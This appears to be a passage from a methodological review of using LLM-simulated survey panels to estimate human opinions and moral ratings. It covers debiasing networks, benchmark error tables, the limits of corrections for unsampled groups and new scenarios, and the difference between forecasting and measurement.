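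The two definitions give different numbers for the same predictions. Bang and colleagues found that, on the older surveys, a formula based on Huang and colleagues' definition typically gave a little over half of their own figure.

*How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?* (Gao, Han and Liang, 2026) measures how much human data a conventional program needs to predict individuals as well as the LLM does. The program needed about 20 observations for hourly wages and 600 for home ownership. A large number can mean that the LLM predicts well or that the program needs a lot of data to learn, so it is not the number of interviews a researcher could skip.

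### Learning a correction from other questions

PPI corrects the estimate for a question that some people have already answered. Jiang and Liu (2026), in *LLM human response alignment via multi-sample debiasing*, instead train a small neural network on questions with human answers and use it to correct simulated answers to other questions. Their network takes the full set of simulated answers as input, while earlier methods of this kind used only one.

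The full set also shows how the answers are spread. If the personas split between 1 and 7 mainly on questions where the model's mean is too high, a network that receives every answer could learn to lower its estimate on those questions. Jiang and Liu prove that, with the best possible predictor, using the full set is never worse than using the mean. With limited training data, the full set could do worse because the network has more inputs to fit.

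The three benchmarks were OpinionQA, Twin-2K-500 (Americans' answers to a long questionnaire) and EEDI (pupils' answers to multiple-choice mathematics questions). None of them tests moral judgement. For each question, GPT-4o answered as 50 personas, and the network learned from 80% of the questions to predict the mean human answer. The table gives the average error on the remaining 20%, in points on the answer scale.

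| Prediction | Twin-2K-500 | OpinionQA | EEDI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected mean of 50 personas | 0.620 | 0.621 | 0.617 |
| Network without simulated answers | 0.674 | 0.468 | 0.384 |
| Network with the mean of 50 personas | 0.572 | 0.355 | 0.307 |
| Network with all 50 answers | 0.347 | 0.305 | 0.256 |

Using all 50 answers reduced the error by 44% on Twin-2K-500, 51% on OpinionQA and 58% on EEDI, compared with the uncorrected mean. But the network in the second row, which received only the wording of each question, achieved about half of the reduction on OpinionQA and two-thirds on EEDI by using the human answers to other questions. The simulated answers made the larger difference on Twin-2K-500, although that test set contained only 21 questions.

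Jiang and Liu also predicted individual answers, using one simulated answer from each of eight models. The largest improvement was again on EEDI, where the error fell from 0.345 to 0.101. A network without simulated answers reached 0.105, so the eight models contributed almost nothing there. They helped somewhat more on the other two benchmarks, lowering the error from 0.476 to 0.442 and from 0.685 to 0.653.

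These corrections use real human answers, whereas Collina and colleagues fitted the weights in the ETHICS experiment to a simulated target. Applying the corrections to moral judgements would require human ratings of a few hundred scenarios for training, and would be worthwhile mainly for a researcher who needs estimates for many more scenarios.

### Groups and scenarios missing from the human sample

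A correction applies only to people like those in the human sample. Suppose a panel's ratings are half a point too low for the people sampled, and half a point too high for a religious minority with no members in the sample. Adding half a point corrects the ratings for the people sampled but makes them a full point too high for the minority. If the sample of 100 includes ten members of the minority, the researcher can estimate a separate correction for them. But even if the panel's ratings correlate with theirs at 0.7, the corrected estimate is only about as precise as the average rating of twenty people.

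A correction may also fail on new scenarios, because an error measured on vignettes about lying may be smaller, larger or reversed on vignettes about gambling. Bang and colleagues' experiments with real answers in the prompt show that the human data must match the target question closely. Adding results for three other questions from the same weekly poll raised the number of respondents Claude Fable 5.2 was worth from 31 to 38.5, and adding results for half the poll raised it to 50.5. The gain was greatest when the prompt included a question from the same set, such as another politician's favourability rating. Recent answers from other pollsters barely helped. Russo and colleagues' value profiles, drawn from human reasons, worked on new dilemmas, but those dilemmas came from the same forum as the originals.

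Getting a few human ratings of every scenario is therefore better than getting many ratings of some. Bang and colleagues compared two ways to use a budget of 50 interviews per question. They found that asking 50 people every question and combining their answers with Claude Fable 5.2's predictions was worth 81 respondents, while asking 100 people half the questions and using their answers to help the model predict the rest was worth 72.

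Human samples also go out of date. Harding and colleagues cite American attitudes to LGBT issues, which changed quickly in the 2000s. A correction based on ratings from before such a change would move the panel towards the old view.

### Measurement and forecast

Some uses of a panel don't need a correction. In *Frontiers in Making up People*, a blog post for a graduate seminar on forecasting, Recht (2026) asks whether polls are measurements or forecasts. A forecast predicts something that will later be counted, such as votes for a candidate. Forecasters don't have to talk to voters, and many experts think economic growth and the president's approval rating predict elections well. A measurement has to be tied to something that already exists, such as the share of people who now support the candidate. Recht thinks LLMs are excellent at prediction but sees no good reason to treat simulated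 people as measurements of real ones.

A hospital that wants to forecast whether its staff will vote for a new transplant rule can use a simulated panel without surveying anyone, provided that the panel has predicted similar votes well. The vote will then show whether the forecast was right. A researcher who reports that 60% of the public find the rule unfair is claiming to have measured public opinion, but without human answers the figure is only a prediction, even if it is correct.

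Prediction can also be enough for choosing which vignettes to test on people, since the human ratings will reveal most of the mistakes. Researchers looking for differences between vignettes still need some caution. Hullman and colleagues cite a replication of 156 experiments in which LLMs reproduced up to 81% of the main effects, but also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that were not significant in people. A researcher who tested only the most promising simulated differences could use much of the human sample to test effects that do not exist.
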